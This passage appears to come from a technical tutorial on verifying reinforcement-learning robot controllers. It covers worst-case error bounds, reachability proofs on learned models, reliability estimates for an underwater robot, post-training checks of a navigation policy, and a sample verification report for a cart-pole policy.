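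A wide error bound is more believable, but it can make the claim false. One push changes the angular velocity of an upright cart-pole by about 0.29 rad/s. If the permitted error is ±0.3 rad/s per step, an error in the direction of the fall can cancel every corrective push, so no policy can keep the pole up.

A smaller bound can still be far more pessimistic than real noise. Suppose random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 m/s affect the cart's velocity at each step, and the policy doesn't correct them. After 500 steps, their sum has a standard deviation of about 0.22 m/s. A verifier that allows three standard deviations at every step has to include a run in which every error is 0.03 m/s in the same direction, which adds up to 15 m/s.

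Over-approximation makes this worse. Suppose the motor halves the pole's angular velocity at each step, with an error of up to ±d. If the pole starts at rest, its true velocity stays within ±2d. Interval arithmetic multiplies the old range by 1.5 at each step instead of 0.5, so after ten steps its range is ±113d.

Small disturbances can prevent a proof. The mountain-car proof worked only for disturbances up to a quarter of the push, and noisy readings cut the number of proved cruise control policies from 20 to 5 out of 22. Reporting the largest bound for which the proof succeeds next to the measured bound is useful, because if the measured bound is larger, the proof doesn't yet apply to the machine.

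One alternative is to accept a statistical claim instead of a worst-case guarantee. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) begin with a small region of starting states that a linear model certifies as safe. They train a policy, test it from random starts with random disturbances, add any failures to the training set, and gradually enlarge the region. The final region was 6.14 times as large as the mathematically certified one for cart-pole and 224 times as large for a quadrotor.

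This result bounds the probability of failure for a random start and disturbance over a fixed horizon, so, like other sampled results, it can miss a small region of failures. In hardware tests, Curcio and colleagues found that policies with larger verified regions performed better, so the region's size seems to be a useful sign of quality.

### Proofs about a learned model

When a system's equations are unknown, a model can be learned from data. *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Gupta and Hwang, 2020) trains a neural network on recorded data to predict the next change in state. It measures the network's errors on separate validation data and allows an error of up to three standard deviations in each variable. A Hamilton-Jacobi solver then computes every state the policy can reach under the learned model with errors up to that limit.

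If the computed set does not overlap any obstacle, the policy is safe in the learned model for any sequence of permitted errors up to the time limit. The reachable sets that Gupta and Hwang call exact are exact only up to numerical error, like those from other grid solvers.

The result holds for the real system only if the model's error stays within the bound throughout the run. If the bound is three standard deviations and the errors are independent and normally distributed, about 0.27% of predictions fall outside it. Over 500 steps, the chance of at least one such error is 74% for a single variable. Such an error needn't cause a crash, but the proof no longer covers that run. Errors may also be larger than in the validation data if the policy takes the robot into states with few recordings.

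The framework labels a policy "unsafe" when the reachable set touches an obstacle, though "unknown" would be more accurate because the errors that lead to the obstacle may never occur in the real system. The framework then works backward from the obstacles to find every starting state that could lead to one, and removes those states from the initial set. The user can still run the policy from the remaining states.

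Gupta and Hwang tested this on a simulated ground robot with two position variables. They trained one model each on 300, 600 and 1,000 samples, and three policies with each model. The reachable sets of all nine policies touched the same obstacle, and calculations with the true equations gave the same result. The selected starting states mostly agreed with random simulations, with small errors for the two models trained on more data. The model trained on 300 samples had the largest prediction errors, but its selected states agreed best with the simulations, possibly because its error bound was wider. One policy had no safe starting states.

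They also tested a simulated drone, for which the method selected fewer starting states than were actually safe. There were no hardware tests.

### A reliability estimate for an underwater robot

Proofs for separate groups of starting states can be combined into an estimate of how often a robot will fail. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, divide the starting states into regions and estimate how often the robot will start in each. Write G(i) for the probability of starting in region i, and P(i) for the probability that a run from there is safe. Then

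failure probability = the sum of G(i) × (1 − P(i)) over all regions

A reachability calculation gives P(i) = 1 if it proves region i safe, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a robot starts in region A 70% of the time, in B 25% and in C 5%, and the verifier proves only A and B safe. The estimated probability of starting in a region not proved safe is then 5%. If the robot later starts in C 20% of the time, the estimate rises to 20%, although the policy and the proofs have not changed.

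Dong and colleagues applied the method to a BlueROV2, an underwater robot that had to enter a docking cage. They sampled 500 starting states in a real water tank and placed a small range around each to allow for sensor error. They followed these ranges with a faster version of POLAR that gives tighter bounds.

The resulting estimates were more pessimistic than those from testing single points, and stabilized as the number of samples grew. Dong and colleagues found that the robot was not very reliable. They attribute this mainly to training that rewarded fast, direct docking but not safety.

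The combined figure depends on several assumptions:

- **Future starts resemble the sampled ones.** Even if they do, 500 independent samples leave a margin of about 6 percentage points at 95% confidence.
- **The physical model is accurate.** The starting states came from a real tank, but the reachability calculations need a complete model of the robot and its surroundings.
- **The samples represent the whole initial space.** The 500 ranges don't cover it, so the overall result is statistical even where the individual checks are proofs.

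The estimate also counts a run as a failure whenever the computed set touches the cage. In some cases the set expanded rapidly while the robot was well inside the cage, so some of the counted failures may not be real.

### Checking a navigation policy after safety training

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, May 2026) combines safety training with a later check of the policy's actions. Its method, VIA, adds a cost for every step on which the robot comes within 0.5 metres of an obstacle. VIA limits the average cost over the worst 10% of episodes rather than over all episodes, which gives rare but dangerous runs more influence on training.

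The policy receives 20 distance readings, the distance and direction to the goal, its previous actions and a running cost budget. It chooses a forward speed and a turning speed. The researchers kept the network small, with hidden layers of 26 neurons, so that POLAR could analyse it.

After training, POLAR bounds both speeds for observation errors of up to 0.01. The program takes the lowest, middle and highest value of each speed, simulates all nine combinations for one control interval, and labels the state safe if none causes a collision. POLAR proves the speed bounds, but the collision check tests only nine combinations within them. He and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the closed loop is safe.

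| | Success | Collisions | States assessed as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIA, simulation | 98.3% | 1.7% | 99.1% |
| VIA, real robot | 90.0% | 8.0% | 99.2% |
| RCPO, which limits the average cost, simulation | 90.0% | 4.0% | 97.4% |
| TD3, no safety constraint, simulation | 76.7% | 15.0% | 98.4% |

The 99.1% figure is a share of states along recorded runs, not of the runs themselves. The check took 2.5 seconds per state and 3.8 minutes per run, so an average run had about 91 states. If 0.9% of states fail the check, that is nearly one per run on average. Even in VIA's collision episodes, 94.4% of the states counted as safe.

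The physical tests used a wheeled Clearpath Jackal robot in a laboratory laid out like the simulation. Over 500 trials, the collision rate was nearly five times as high as in simulation, while the share of safe states hardly changed. He et al. interpret the steady share as evidence that the policy kept its safety margins on the real robot. It seems better evidence that the measure leaves out much of what causes collisions. The comparison between TD3 and RCPO supports this reading, since TD3 collided more often but had a higher share of safe states.

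### What a verification report should state

A verification report should specify the exact policy and equations the verifier used, the initial set of states where runs may start, what counts as failure, and how long the guarantee lasts. It should also give every error bound and its source. If the proof covers only part of the initial set, the report should give the fraction of the set's volume that is covered and indicate whether the rest is unsafe or unknown.

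The single-box calculation for the two-neuron cart-pole policy gives a complete example:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Policy | Push right if 2θ + ω is at least zero, otherwise left |
| System | Gymnasium's CartPole-v1 equations, pushes of 10 newtons, steps of 0.02 seconds |
| Initial set | All four variables within ±0.05 |
| Unsafe set | Cart more than 2.4 metres from the centre, or pole more than 12 degrees from vertical |
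| Horizon | 7 steps, or 0.14 seconds |
| Disturbances | None |
| Observations | Exact |
| Search domain | None, because the calculation follows the sets forward from the initial set |
| Method | Interval arithmetic, with one box per step and both pushes allowed |
| Arithmetic | Real numbers, with bounds rounded outward |
| Result | Safe from the whole initial set through step 7, unknown from step 8 |
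| Smallest margin | The pole leans at most 10.8 degrees, and the cart stays within 0.15 metres of the centre |
| Hardware tests | None |

The table shows how weak this result is, although "verified safe" would be a true summary of it. The calculation allows both pushes at every step, so it proves the same claim for every policy, even one that always pushes right. For the same reason, errors in the observations can't invalidate the result.

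The margin also roughly shows how much model error the result can tolerate. Adding the ±0.017 rad/s error for a pole that is 5% too long raises the largest lean to about 11.2 degrees, so the pole still stays within its limit for seven steps. To make a claim about a real cart, the user would have to replace "none" under disturbances with measured bounds, state the number of runs and the conditions behind them, and repeat the calculation.
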